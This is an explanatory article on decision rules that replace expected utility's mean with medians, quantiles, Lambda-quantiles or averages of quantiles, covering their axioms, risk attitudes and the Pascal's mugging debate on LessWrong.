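# Alternatives to expected utility: choosing by medians, averages of quantiles and robust statistics

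## What does expected utility do, and what would replace the mean?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose rationally when results are uncertain. A person who follows it assigns each possible result a number, called its utility, with better results getting higher numbers. For each option, she multiplies the utility of every result by its probability and adds up the products to get the option's expected utility. She then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

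That total is a probability-weighted mean, and two features of means have bothered people. Calculating a mean requires numbers, so someone who can only rank results from worst to best cannot do it. Means are also sensitive to extremes, so a single result with a large enough utility can determine the choice, however improbable it is. A few economists and, separately, some writers on blogs and web forums have proposed rules that keep the probabilities but summarise the distribution differently. The simplest replaces the mean with the median. Others use a different quantile, the plain average of several quantiles, or a trimmed mean, which cuts a fixed share of probability from each end of the distribution and averages what remains.

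### Lotteries, quantiles and dominance

Decision theorists call a risky option a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The three lotteries below have pay-offs in units of value, so an outcome of 20 is twice as good as one of 10.

| Lottery | Pay-offs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 for sure | 10 | 10 |
| Usual | 15 with probability 0.8, −100 with probability 0.2 | −8 | 15 |
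| Long shot | 2,000 with probability 0.01, 0 otherwise | 20 | 0 |

Ranking the options by the mean of these values puts Long shot first, then Safe, then Usual, and ranking them by the median reverses that order. Usual beats Safe four times out of five, and the median doesn't depend on how bad the fifth time is. Long shot gives nothing 99 times in 100, so its median is zero however large the prize is.

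The other rules require a few more terms. The cumulative distribution function of a lottery, F, gives the probability that the outcome is x or lower, for each level x. For Usual, F is 0 below −100, 0.2 from −100 up to 15, and 1 from 15 onward. The quantile function contains the same information but goes from probabilities to outcomes. For a probability τ between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile is the smallest value x for which the outcome is x or lower with probability at least τ. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010), by the economist Marzena Rostek, uses essentially this definition. The τ-quantile of Usual is −100 for every τ up to 0.2 and 15 for every τ above that. For Long shot, it is 0 for τ up to 0.99 and 2,000 above that. Every quantile of Safe is 10. The median is the 0.5-quantile.

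If we plot the quantiles of Usual against τ, the mean is the area under the line. The line has a height of −100 over a width of 0.2 and a height of 15 over a width of 0.8, so the mean is −8. The median is the height of the line at τ = 0.5. Many rules fall between these two, averaging the heights at several points, over part of the range, or with unequal weights.

Some lotteries can be compared without summarizing them. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given level, and more likely to exceed at least one. Equivalently, every quantile of the dominating lottery is at least as high as the other's, and at least one is higher. Haim Levy and Yoram Kroll proved this equivalence in 1978, and Manski and Mullahy (2025) restate it in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* If the prize in Long shot rose from 2,000 to 3,000,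 for example, the new lottery would dominate the old one. Manski and Mullahy hold that any reasonable decision rule must at least never rank a dominated lottery higher, and the mean and every quantile meet this requirement. But one lottery rarely dominates another. Safe is more likely than Usual to exceed −50 and less likely to exceed 12, so neither dominates, and the same is true of the other two pairs. To choose among the three lotteries, a person needs some way of weighing the good parts of a distribution against the bad.

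### The axioms and the theorem

Why should the trade go by the mean? The best-known answer comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose book on game theory appeared in 1944. They started from preferences between lotteries and asked what those preferences would have to be like for expected utility to describe them. Their conditions mention mixtures. A mixture of two lotteries is a lottery with a first stage, such as a coin toss, that determines which of the two the person plays. In plain words, and following the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), there are four axioms:

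- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds a first lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, she finds the first at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if one lottery lies between two others in her ranking, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good to her as the one in the middle.
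- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them she prefers.

Expected utility depends mostly on the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers Safe to Long shot. Now suppose she gets the lottery she chooses only if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. Independence requires her to still choose Safe. The usual justification is that the outcome on tails is the same either way, so it should make no difference to her choice.

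The theorem is that if a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility, calculated with those numbers, is higher. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also the only difference between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The theorem applies even to a choice made only once, so it doesn't rely on the older argument that people who follow expected utility do better in the long run. Philosophers have also come to rely on that argument less. The theorem does assume the axioms, so anyone who wants a different summary of the distribution has to give up at least one of them. The median rule, for example, satisfies completeness and transitivity but violates continuity and independence.

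The theorem also answered a difficulty about where utilities come from. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts how, early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, the ordinalists, argued that choices reveal only an order. If someone takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer can write down 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 0 and −8. If the ordinalists were right, the mean's ranking of lotteries would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. For example, the five outcomes in the three lotteries, −100, 0, 10, 15 and 2,000, can be relabelled −5, 0, 10, 15 and 500 without changing their order. Usual then has a mean of 11, Safe of 10 and Long shot of 5, which reverses the mean's ranking of the three lotteries. The medians keep their order under any relabelling that preserves the ranking of outcomes.

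Von Neumann solved this problem by considering choices between bets as well as choices between sure things. Frank Ramsey had proposed much the same method in 1926. We set the utility of getting 0 at zero and the utility of getting 2,000 at one. We then offer a person either 10 for sure or a ticket that pays 2,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and adjust p until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at p = 0.02, the utility of 10 is 0.02, because the ticket's expected utility is 0.02 and she finds the two equally good. We can find her other utilities by offering further bets. Long shot has an expected utility of 0.01 for her, which is less than 0.02, so she prefers Safe. She is still maximising expected utility, even though Long shot has twice the mean value.

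### Where the proposals come from

Charles Manski, an econometrician, instead accepted that utility might be no more than a ranking and asked which decision rules could still be used. His working paper *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986), published in the journal *Theory and Decision* in 1988, studies two. A quantile maximiser picks the option with the highest τ-quantile, for one fixed τ. A "utility mass" maximiser picks the option with the best chance of a result above some fixed threshold. Manski traced the threshold rule back at least to Harald Cramér in 1930 but knew of no earlier proposal of the quantile rule. He saw both as further ways of being rational under uncertainty, and as showing that rational choice is possible with utilities that only rank outcomes. He did not think that they dominated expected utility or that they would explain the well-known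 anomalies in people's behaviour.

Few people followed this up for a long time. When Rostek gave the quantile rule its own axioms in 2010, she knew of only one other recent contribution, by Christopher Chambers, apart from work on the two extreme cases of choosing the option with the best worst outcome or the one with the highest possible outcome.

*Median Expectation & Robust Utility*, a blog post of February 2013, made the same proposal outside economics, but its motivation came from robust statistics, the study of summaries that a small probability of extreme values can change only a little. The post notes that "expected value" is an ordinary phrase that statisticians have defined as the mean, and considers how decision theory would change if they defined it as the median instead. It lists as advantages that a median exists in cases where the mean is infinite, and that improbable outcomes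 with enormous utilities no longer dominate the decision.

The second advantage arose from Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, described in a post of the same name on 19 October 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

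The stranger is almost certainly lying, but someone who goes by expected utility and cares about each life equally has to multiply the probability that he is telling the truth by the number of lives at stake. For the product to be worth less than five dollars, the probability would have to be almost unimaginably small, and it is hard to see what would justify so extreme a figure. It does not help to adopt the common idea that a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is, because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write down. LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* entry attributes the difficulty to the fact that utilities can grow much faster than probabilities shrink. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

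Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, is similar, but it relies on an infinite reward, and many people attribute its odd conclusion to the infinity. That explanation doesn't work for the mugging, where the reward is finite. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger assures Pascal that his powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over his wallet. Long shot is a milder case of the same problem. If we cut its probability from one in a hundred to one in a billion and raise the prize to keep the mean at 20, it still has a higher mean than Safe.

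In March 2015 Houshalter, a user of the web forum LessWrong, asked there why people should not maximise "median expected utility" instead. Houshalter had read many proposed solutions to the mugging and thought that most addressed the story but not the underlying problem, which was the use of the mean. On 8 September Stuart Armstrong proposed the same rule at greater length in *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015), apparently without having seen the earlier comment, since Houshalter mentioned it in a reply to the post. Armstrong's median maximiser refuses the mugger, at least when there are not too many muggers. The next day, in *Mean of quantiles* (2015), Armstrong suggested a compromise, which was to average the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, or, more generally, the n−1 values that cut a distribution into n equally probable parts. He credited the idea to a comment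 by Houshalter.

### Two senses of "utility"

Readers immediately objected that the forum proposals misunderstand the word "utility". On the von Neumann–Morgenstern account, an observer infers a person's utilities from her bets by assuming that she maximises mean utility, so asking whether she should maximise the median instead looks like a confusion. "Utility is defined as the thing that you maximize the expected value of," Vaniver (2015) replied to Houshalter, adding that this sounds silly but is deeper than it looks. When Houshalter later wrote a longer post, *Against Expected Utility*, a reader named VincentYu made the same complaint more sharply, calling the post a typical mischaracterisation of utility functions.

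Alex Mennen gave the clearest version, in the comments on Armstrong's second post. In it, an agent cares only about the number of happy people, n, and considers twice as many twice as good, so n is the value of the outcome. To evaluate a lottery, the agent takes the mean of f(n), where f is a strictly increasing function that is not a straight line, and then applies the inverse of f to turn the result back into a number of people. The agent therefore does not maximise mean value, but its preferences still satisfy all the axioms, and its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is f(n).

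Mennen suggested the arctangent for f, a curve that rises steeply near zero and then flattens out. With this f, Safe is worth 10, Usual about 1.2 and Long shot about 0.016. An orthodox expected utility maximiser can therefore rank the lotteries in an order that matches neither their mean values nor their median values. Someone who dislikes Long shot can keep the theory and choose a curved f.

Houshalter answered that utility is a separate idea from any mean. People can say that one outcome is better than another, and perhaps how much better, before anyone offers them a bet. Houshalter was content to speak of a "value function" instead if the word "utility" is now reserved for the theorem's meaning. Taking the mean is then one of several ways to get from the values of outcomes to a choice between lotteries. *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* gave much the same reply to a commenter who thought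 the median proposal had things backwards, saying that there are at least two systems for extending preferences over certain outcomes to preferences over gambles, and that one of them uses medians.

Philosophers were debating what a utility function represents long before the forum was. Some hold that it corresponds to something real, such as the strength of a desire or the perceived goodness of an outcome. Others hold that it is only a convenient way of representing preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Maurice Allais in the first camp and Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi in the second. On the second view, it is not obvious that there is a prior measure of value whose median someone could take.

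Even on that view, expected utility theory is not true by definition. Schwarz considers whether von Neumann's method automatically makes everybody a maximiser of expected utility, and answers "not quite". If someone's preferences break the axioms, no assignment of utilities will make her choices maximise expected utility, so she has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. This is true of a person who consistently follows the median. Defining utility as the thing whose mean she maximises gives her no reason to change, and the dispute is about whether she should obey the axioms.

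Mennen's example is a stronger objection, because it gives the critics most of what they wanted while giving up less. Houshalter replied that f cannot solve the problem, because it depends only on outcomes and not on their probabilities. An f flat enough to stop a tiny chance of a vast prize from dominating will also make a person nearly indifferent to a vast prize that is almost certain. Another commenter objected that Houshalter had tried only a straight line and a curve with far too low an upper bound. That is fair, but a bound high enough to leave ordinary choices unchanged can still let fairly small chances of fairly large prizes dominate, so the objection does not fully answer Houshalter's complaint.

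The difference between the two senses matters very little for the median. Since f is strictly increasing, the lottery with the highest median value also has the highest median f(value), and a ranking of outcomes is enough to identify it. That was Manski's reason for studying quantiles, and Houshalter made the same observation to Mennen. Trimmed means and averages of quantiles add numbers together, so a nonlinear change of scale can change which lottery wins. Anyone who proposes them therefore needs to explain what the numbers measure, without inferring the numbers from people's bets by assuming that people maximise the mean.

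## How does choosing by the median or another quantile work?

A quantile maximiser prefers F to G exactly when Q_τ(F) > Q_τ(G), where the τ-quantile Q_τ(F) is the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ τ. If a lottery has finitely many outcomes, its τ-quantile is also the highest amount that it has more than a 1 − τ chance of matching or beating. Someone with τ = 0.25 therefore compares such lotteries by the highest amount that each has more than a 75% chance of reaching.

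*Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule with two lotteries. Lottery A pays 6 with probability 0.3 and 10 otherwise. Lottery B pays 2 with probability 0.1 and 16 otherwise.

| Level τ | Quantile of A | Quantile of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | 6 | 2 | A |
| above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 6 | 16 | B |
| above 0.3 | 10 | 16 | B |

Only someone with a τ of 0.1 or less chooses A. The gap between the quantiles narrows from 10 to 6 at τ = 0.3, but this doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on which quantile is higher. If the chance of getting 2 from B rises from 0.1 to 0.8, B's quantile stays at 2 until τ = 0.8, so everyone with a τ of 0.8 or less chooses A, including a median maximiser, who chose B before.

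Rostek points out that a quantile maximiser always finds a lottery exactly as good as getting one of its outcomes for sure. A is therefore worth either 6 or 10 to a quantile maximiser, and never an amount in between, such as its mean of 8.8.

### Only the order of outcomes matters

Suppose we relabel the outcomes with a strictly increasing function f. Manski's proof that this changes nothing is short:

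- The outcome X is at most x exactly when f(X) is at most f(x), so these two events have the same probability.
- The smallest level at which that probability reaches τ is therefore f(Q_τ(X)), which means that Q_τ(f(X)) = f(Q_τ(X)).

Since f preserves order, the lottery with the higher quantile before the relabelling also has the higher quantile after it.

One benefit of the rule is that it works when outcomes have an order but no natural numerical values. Rostek mentions careers, school grades and online ratings. Suppose a student can choose between a course that will certainly earn her a B and one that will earn her an A with probability 0.6 and a D otherwise. If she chooses by the median, she takes the second course. To calculate expected utilities, she would first have to decide how much worse a D is than a B, compared with how much better an A is. Many sets of numbers would keep the grades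 in order, and which course has the higher expected utility depends on the set she picks.

Even someone who has a numerical scale may not trust it, but correcting the scale won't change a choice made by a quantile as long as the ranking of outcomes stays the same. An adviser can also fix a quantile τ and make recommendations to people with different tastes, knowing only that they all prefer more to less.

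Rostek found that the median has a further advantage in opinion polls. In her example, a planner asks citizens how dense a road network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1, and announces beforehand whether he will build the mean or the median of their answers. Their true wishes are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. If the planner uses the mean, a citizen who wants 0.48 expects the others to average 0.5, so she understates her wish to pull the result down. With 11 citizens, her best answer is 0.28, and someone who wants 0.4 does best to answer 0. If he uses the median, she can't do better than to tell the truth, because moving an answer further from the median on the same side doesn't change the median. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare than the mean, even though the planner aimed to maximise the sum of everyone's utility.

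The drawback is that the size of a loss below the chosen quantile doesn't affect the choice. If we replace the 2 in the original lottery B with a loss of a million, everyone with a τ above 0.1 still chooses B. Improving a lottery can also make no difference, so a quantile maximiser may be indifferent between a lottery and one that dominates it. Manski repaired this defect by breaking ties with further quantiles.

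For the same reason, quantile maximisers have no general preference for spreading their risks. Suppose an investor with a τ of 0.05 has 100 to lend, and each of two firms has an independent 4% chance of paying nothing back. If she lends everything to one firm, she gets 100 back with probability 0.96, so the 0.05-quantile is 100. If she lends 50 to each, the chance that at least one fails is about 7.8%, and the quantile drops to 50. She therefore lends everything to one firm, although splitting the money would cut her chance of losing all of it from 4% to 0.16%. Rostek warns against using the rule where the spread of outcomes is a concern.

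### τ as an attitude to risk

In expected utility theory, the shape of a person's utility function reflects her attitude to risk. If the function flattens out as outcomes improve, she is cautious. Bending the function has no effect on a quantile maximiser's choices, and Manski showed that her attitude to risk lies in τ instead.

Manski compared the riskiness of two lotteries by the way their distribution functions cross. Between 2 and 6, A's function is 0 and B's is 0.1, because only B can pay so little. From 6 up to 16, A's function is higher. A's function therefore starts below B's and crosses it once, and Manski calls B the riskier lottery of such a pair. The functions cross at a height of 0.1, which is also where the choice switches.

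This is easiest to see with smooth distributions, as Manski and Mullahy explain. The two distribution functions cross at some height p\*, where both lotteries have the same quantile. The safer lottery has the higher quantile at every level below p\*, and the riskier one does at every level above it. A person whose τ is below p\* therefore takes the safer lottery, and a person whose τ is above p\* takes the riskier one.

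Expected utility theorists usually compare riskiness through mean-preserving spreads, in which one distribution is more spread out than another with the same mean. Unlike single crossing, this requires numerical outcomes and equal means. The closest analogue is the quantile-preserving spread, which Haim Mendelson introduced in 1987. Y is such a spread of X if the two share some quantile q and Y is at least as likely as X to fall at or below any level under q and to exceed any level above q. For example, let X be uniformly distributed between 8 and 16, and Y between 0 and 40. Both have a 0.25-quantile of 10, and Y is more spread out on either side of it. Anyone with a τ below 0.25 prefers X and anyone with a τ above 0.25 prefers Y, even though the means differ (12 for X and 20 for Y).

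We can rank people using the same idea. If someone with a high τ prefers a sure amount to a lottery, anyone with a lower τ prefers it too, because a lottery's quantile can't rise as τ falls. De Castro and colleagues prove that this comparison orders all quantile maximisers by τ. Rostek adds that the measure applies to both large and small gambles and doesn't depend on wealth.

She applies this to insurance, using a simplified version of the US Medicare plan for prescription drugs. If insurers charge fair prices, expected utility theory predicts that everyone with a utility function that flattens out will buy full cover. Among quantile maximisers, only those with τ = 0 would do so. The rest would insure against a typical case, buying less cover the higher their τ, and some would buy none.

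A quantile maximiser with a lower τ is more cautious, but even a fairly cautious one will accept some gambles that most people would consider reckless. The lottery called Usual in the previous section pays 15 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 with probability 0.2. Someone with a τ of 0.25 prefers it to a sure 10, and would still prefer it if the loss were a million, because she guards against bad outcomes that have a probability of at least 0.25 and ignores rarer ones.

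The lowest and highest values of τ give two old rules, maximin and maximax. At τ = 0 the usual definition of a quantile doesn't work, because F(x) ≥ 0 holds for every x, so Rostek defines the 0-quantile as the lowest outcome that has positive probability. Someone who maximises it follows maximin, choosing the option with the best worst case. At τ = 1 she follows maximax, choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Between A and B, she would choose A under maximin and B under maximax.

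Critics often complain that both rules base decisions on outcomes that may be extreme and very unlikely. Someone who strictly followed maximin would never invest or drive. Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes. But this average depends on the numerical scale, and it ignores probabilities except for whether they are zero. The quantiles between the extremes need no numerical scale and do take account of how likely the outcomes are.

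### Rostek's axioms

Manski started from the formula and worked out its consequences. Rostek went the other way and asked what a person's choices must be like for her to count as a quantile maximiser. She used a framework that Leonard Savage developed in 1954, in which nobody supplies the probabilities. A person chooses among acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. An event is a set of states. The aim is to recover both τ and the person's probabilities from her preferences among acts. There are five axioms:

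- Ordering: her preferences are complete and transitive.
- Pivotal monotonicity: for every act, there is one event whose outcome fixes the act's value. The exact condition follows below.
- Comparative probability: suppose she would rather have a good outcome on event E and a bad one on event F than the reverse. Changing the outcomes in all other states may make her indifferent, but it never makes her strictly prefer the reverse.
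- Non-degeneracy: there are at least two acts between which she is not indifferent.
- Event continuity: if she strictly prefers one two-outcome bet to another, we can divide the states into finitely many events so small that adding any one of them to the losing side of the better bet doesn't overturn her preference. (At the extremes of τ the condition takes a slightly different form.)

Choosing by a quantile rests mainly on a condition called pivotal monotonicity. Suppose a market stall loses 50 in a storm and earns 10 in rain, 40 under cloud and 90 in sunshine. Its owner chooses by the median and gives these kinds of weather probabilities of 0.2, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3. The chance of earning 10 or less is 0.45 and the chance of earning 40 or less is 0.7, so the stall is worth 40 to her. Cloud is the pivotal event because the stall's value is what it earns under cloud. The stall would still be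 worth 40 if the storm cost her 5,000 or if sunshine brought in only 41, but it would be worth 35 if cloudy days earned 35.

The axiom describes this pattern without mentioning probabilities. It requires every act to have a pivotal event, on which the act gives a single outcome x. The person remains indifferent if we replace the outcomes better than x with any others at least as good as x, and the outcomes worse than x with any others no better than x. If we instead replace x with some y, and keep the other outcomes on their own sides of y, she prefers the act with x exactly when she prefers x to y.

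The stall's value can change if another outcome moves from one side of cloud to the other. If rainy days earned 60 instead of 10, rain would become better than cloud. The chance of earning 40 or less would fall to 0.45, so rain would become the pivotal event and the stall would be worth 60.

Rostek's main theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if she ranks acts by the τ-quantile for some τ from 0 to 1. For a numerical version, the set of outcomes must also be small enough for numbers to represent its order. Her choices determine τ uniquely, but any utility function that ranks the outcomes in the same order fits them equally well.

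The theorem also covers beliefs. If τ lies strictly between 0 and 1, exactly one probability measure fits the person's choices. This is surprising, since she evaluates each act by a single point of its distribution, and the standard method of discovering beliefs fails with her. In that method, she is offered the same prize on either of two events, and her choice shows which she thinks more likely. Suppose she goes by the median and gives event E a probability of 0.3 and event F 0.2. Each bet is more likely to lose than to win, so both have the same median and she is indifferent between them.

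Rostek solved this by adding a third event, G, to both bets. If G doesn't overlap with E or F and has a probability of 0.25, then a bet on "E or G" wins with probability 0.55 and a bet on "F or G" with probability 0.45. Now only the first bet has the prize as its median. Someone who chooses by the median therefore takes the first bet, which reveals that she thinks E is more likely than F. Rostek built up the whole probability measure by comparing small events in this way and then combining them.

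The method doesn't work for τ = 0 or τ = 1. People at these extremes care only about which outcomes are possible, so we can learn very little from their choices about how likely they think events are. A capacity is like a probability measure in that a larger event never gets a smaller number, but the numbers needn't add up. Many different capacities fit these people's choices equally well. Rostek also showed that comparative probability is the only one of the five axioms that makes beliefs add up. Without it, the person still maximises a quantile, but of a distribution calculated from a capacity. We can therefore test whether a quantile maximiser's beliefs are probabilities by checking whether their choices satisfy this axiom.

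### From three axioms to one

Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, took probabilities as given and looked for every way of summarising a distribution by one number that meets three conditions. Monotonicity requires that a distribution never get a lower number than one it dominates. Ordinal covariance requires that if we relabel the outcomes with a strictly increasing, continuous function, the summary changes in the same way. The third condition, a one-sided form of continuity, settles cases such as a coin toss between 0 and 10, where any number from 0 to 10 could reasonably count as the median.

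Quantiles are the only summaries that meet all three. Rostek considers this a compelling reason to study them, because a rule that uses only the order of outcomes and respects dominance essentially has to be a quantile rule.

Manski's other rule, which maximises the chance of a result above a fixed threshold, also needs only a ranking of outcomes. It is not a counterexample, though, because ordinal covariance rules out a threshold that stays fixed when the outcomes change. With a threshold of 5, the rule favours A over B, because A is certain to exceed 5 and B exceeds it with probability 0.9. If we subtract 3 from every outcome, the rule favours B, which still exceeds 5 with probability 0.9, while A now does so with probability 0.7.

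Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, reduced the three conditions to a single axiom, ordinality, which is slightly stronger than ordinal covariance. It requires the summary to change along with every continuous increasing relabelling, including those with flat stretches, which merge different outcomes into one. A summary satisfies ordinality if and only if it is a quantile.

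One part of the proof starts with a lottery that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and calls its summary p. Relabelling this lottery's outcomes with another lottery's quantile function, Q, produces that other lottery, provided its possible outcomes form a bounded range without gaps. By ordinality, the summary of the new lottery must be Q(p), its p-quantile. Most of the rest of the proof deals with lotteries such as A and B, whose possible outcomes have gaps between them.

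Respect for dominance no longer has to be assumed, because it can be derived. If a relabelling f never lowers an outcome, the summary of the relabelled lottery is f applied to the original summary, so it can't be lower than the original. Fadina and colleagues extended this result from relabellings to all pairs of lotteries. They also proved a version for preferences. Suppose a person's preferences depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, every lottery is as good to her as some sure amount, and no continuous increasing relabelling overturns a preference. Then she must be maximising a quantile, minimising one, or indifferent among all lotteries. If she prefers more to less, she must be maximising a quantile.

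If we also allow decreasing relabellings, the median is the only quantile that still picks out the same outcome, again assuming distributions without gaps. Reversing the sign of every outcome turns the τ-quantile into the (1 − τ)-quantile, and these coincide only at τ = 0.5. This symmetry is a good reason for a statistician to favour the median, but a weaker one for someone choosing between lotteries, who doesn't need to treat better and worse as interchangeable.

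How persuasive the one-axiom theorem is depends less on the number of axioms than on the strength of this one. Ordinality implies that someone who chooses B over A must still choose B when a loss of a million replaces the 2. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject ordinality, and with it this argument for quantiles. The argument is much more persuasive for someone who can only rank outcomes, since she has no basis for calling one loss enormous and another small.

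### Probability levels that vary with the outcome

One way to relax ordinality without giving it up entirely is to let the probability level depend on the outcome. Marco Frittelli and colleagues introduced this idea into finance in 2014. They replaced the fixed level τ with a function Λ, and the Λ-quantile of a lottery is the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ Λ(x). If Λ is constant, this is an ordinary quantile.

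Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, give the example of a risk manager deciding how much capital to hold against losses. She has a reference figure of, say, 50 million. Λ is 0.99 for losses up to 50 million and 0.95 for larger ones. If the 95% quantile of losses is 60 million, she holds 60 million. If the 95% quantile is 30 million and the 99% quantile is 45 million, she holds 45 million. If the two quantiles are 30 and 80 million, she holds 50 million because the reference figure lies between them.

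Someone choosing between lotteries can use the same device, for example with Λ equal to 0.5 for outcomes up to 0 and 0.1 for outcomes above 0. They then value a lottery at more than 0 only if the chance of ending up with 0 or less is under 10%. The lottery Usual, which loses 100 with probability 0.2, has a median of 15, but they value it at only 0. They therefore prefer a sure 10, whereas an ordinary median maximiser would choose Usual. If the chance of the loss falls to 0.05, they value the lottery at 15, whether the loss is 100 or a million.

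The key axiom in Bellini and Peri's treatment, locality, builds in that insensitivity: if a distribution changes only outside some interval around its value, the value stays the same. Locality, respect for dominance, a continuity condition and the requirement that a sure amount be worth itself together characterise the Λ-quantiles for which Λ never increases. In the first version of their paper, Fadina, Liu and Wang (2021) describe locality as a numerical counterpart of Rostek's pivotal monotonicity. They show that only ordinary quantiles remain if we also require that adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the value.

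Chambers, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance*, derive the same family from different conditions. Max-stability concerns the least favourable lottery that is at least as good as both of two given lotteries in the sense of dominance, and requires its value to equal the higher of their two values. For A and B, this lottery pays 6 with probability 0.1 and 16 otherwise. Its median is 16, the higher of the two original medians, so the median meets the requirement here. Its mean is 15, which is more than the mean of either A or B, so the mean violates max-stability. Min-stability requires the most favourable lottery that is no better than either of the two to have the lower of their values. Given a continuity condition, and provided that different sure amounts have different values, only Λ-quantiles with a non-increasing Λ have both properties,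 up to a relabelling of the values.

These functions had already appeared in the theory of voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that they describe the only efficient ways of combining votes along a line that treat all voters alike and give nobody a reason to misreport. The median in the planner's road poll is one of them, and the others are medians of the real voters' ballots combined with some fixed ballots. Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, credit Ruodu Wang with noticing the equivalent fact about lotteries, that a Λ-quantile with a decreasing Λ is an ordinary quantile of the lottery mixed with a fixed reference lottery. In the example with levels of 0.5 and 0.1, we give the original lottery a weight of 5/7 and a sure 0 a weight of 2/7, then take the 5/14-quantile of the mixture, which for Usual is again 0.

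Bellini and Liebrich measure how ordinal a Λ-quantile is by the set of strictly increasing, continuous relabellings that it follows. The set includes all such relabellings if Λ is constant, but only the one that leaves every outcome unchanged if Λ is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. The two-level rules are in between, since they follow every relabelling that leaves the reference level unchanged. Someone who uses the levels 0.5 and 0.1 therefore needs to know only how outcomes rank and which of them count as losses.

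## What is the mean of quantiles, and how close does it come to the mean?

Someone who chooses by a single quantile judges each lottery by one point of its distribution, and the outcomes below that point can get much worse without changing her choice. An obvious remedy is to average several points, as Armstrong proposed. For a whole number n, the mean of quantiles is

M_n = [Q(1/n) + Q(2/n) + … + Q((n−1)/n)] / (n−1),

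where Q(τ) is the τ-quantile. The n−1 values in the brackets are the cut points that divide the distribution into n equally probable parts. With n = 2 the only cut point is the median, and with n = 4 the cut points are the quartiles.

Armstrong suspected that M_n tends to the mean as n grows, and a commenter called gjm confirmed it. If we plot a lottery's quantiles against τ, the mean is the area under the curve. We can estimate that area by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into n strips of equal width and drawing a rectangle in each, as high as the curve at the strip's edge. The total area of the rectangles is called a Riemann sum. M_n is such a sum, except that it leaves out one strip and divides by n−1 instead of n, and these differences matter less as n grows.

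M_n always lies between the mean of the distribution with its best 1/n cut off and the mean with its worst 1/n cut off. This is because quantiles never fall as τ rises, so each rectangle is at least as large as the area under the line just to its left and at most as large as the area just to its right. If the lottery has a mean, both of these trimmed means approach it as n grows.

The table shows M_n for the three lotteries from the first section. Safe pays 10 for sure, Usual pays 15 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 otherwise, and Long shot pays 2,000 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise.

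| n | Safe | Usual | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −10.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −8.2 | 0 |
| 101 | 10 | −8 | 20 |
| 200 | 10 | −8.1 | 10.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 | −8.0 | 18.0 |
| Mean | 10 | −8 | 20 |

### What n decides

Usual ranks first when n is 4 or less, Safe when n is between 5 and 100, and Long shot when n is 101 or more. The lowest cut point is at 1/n, so the loss in Usual, which has a probability of 0.2, enters the average only when n is at least 5. The highest cut point is at 1 − 1/n, and Long shot's quantile is zero up to and including 0.99, so its prize enters the average only when n is at least 101.

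In general, the worst outcome of a lottery counts only if its probability is at least 1/n, and the best outcome only if its probability is more than 1/n. How good or bad the outcome is doesn't affect whether it counts, but greatly affects M_n once it does. If the prize in Long shot were 2 billion, M_100 would still be zero, while M_101 would be 20 million.

M_n doesn't approach the mean smoothly. For every n from 101 to 200, Long shot has exactly one cut point above 0.99, and the value at that point is divided by a number that grows with n. Long shot's M_n therefore falls from 20 at n = 101 to 10.05 at n = 200, barely enough to beat Safe. It returns to 20 at n = 201, when a second cut point passes 0.99. Small changes in probability can have equally large effects. With n = 100, raising the chance of the prize from 1% to 1.1% raises Long shot's M_n from zero to about 20.

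The choice of n therefore largely determines how improbable an extreme outcome must be before it stops mattering. Armstrong noted that someone who uses a large enough n will pay Pascal's mugger. But his proposal includes no way of choosing n, and two people who agree about every outcome and probability can make opposite choices because one uses 100 and the other 101. The commenter Lumifer asked what the compromise between median and mean was supposed to optimise, and how anyone could tell a good compromise from a bad one. Houshalter replied that the choice was somewhat subjective, since there is no objective way to compress a distribution into one number.

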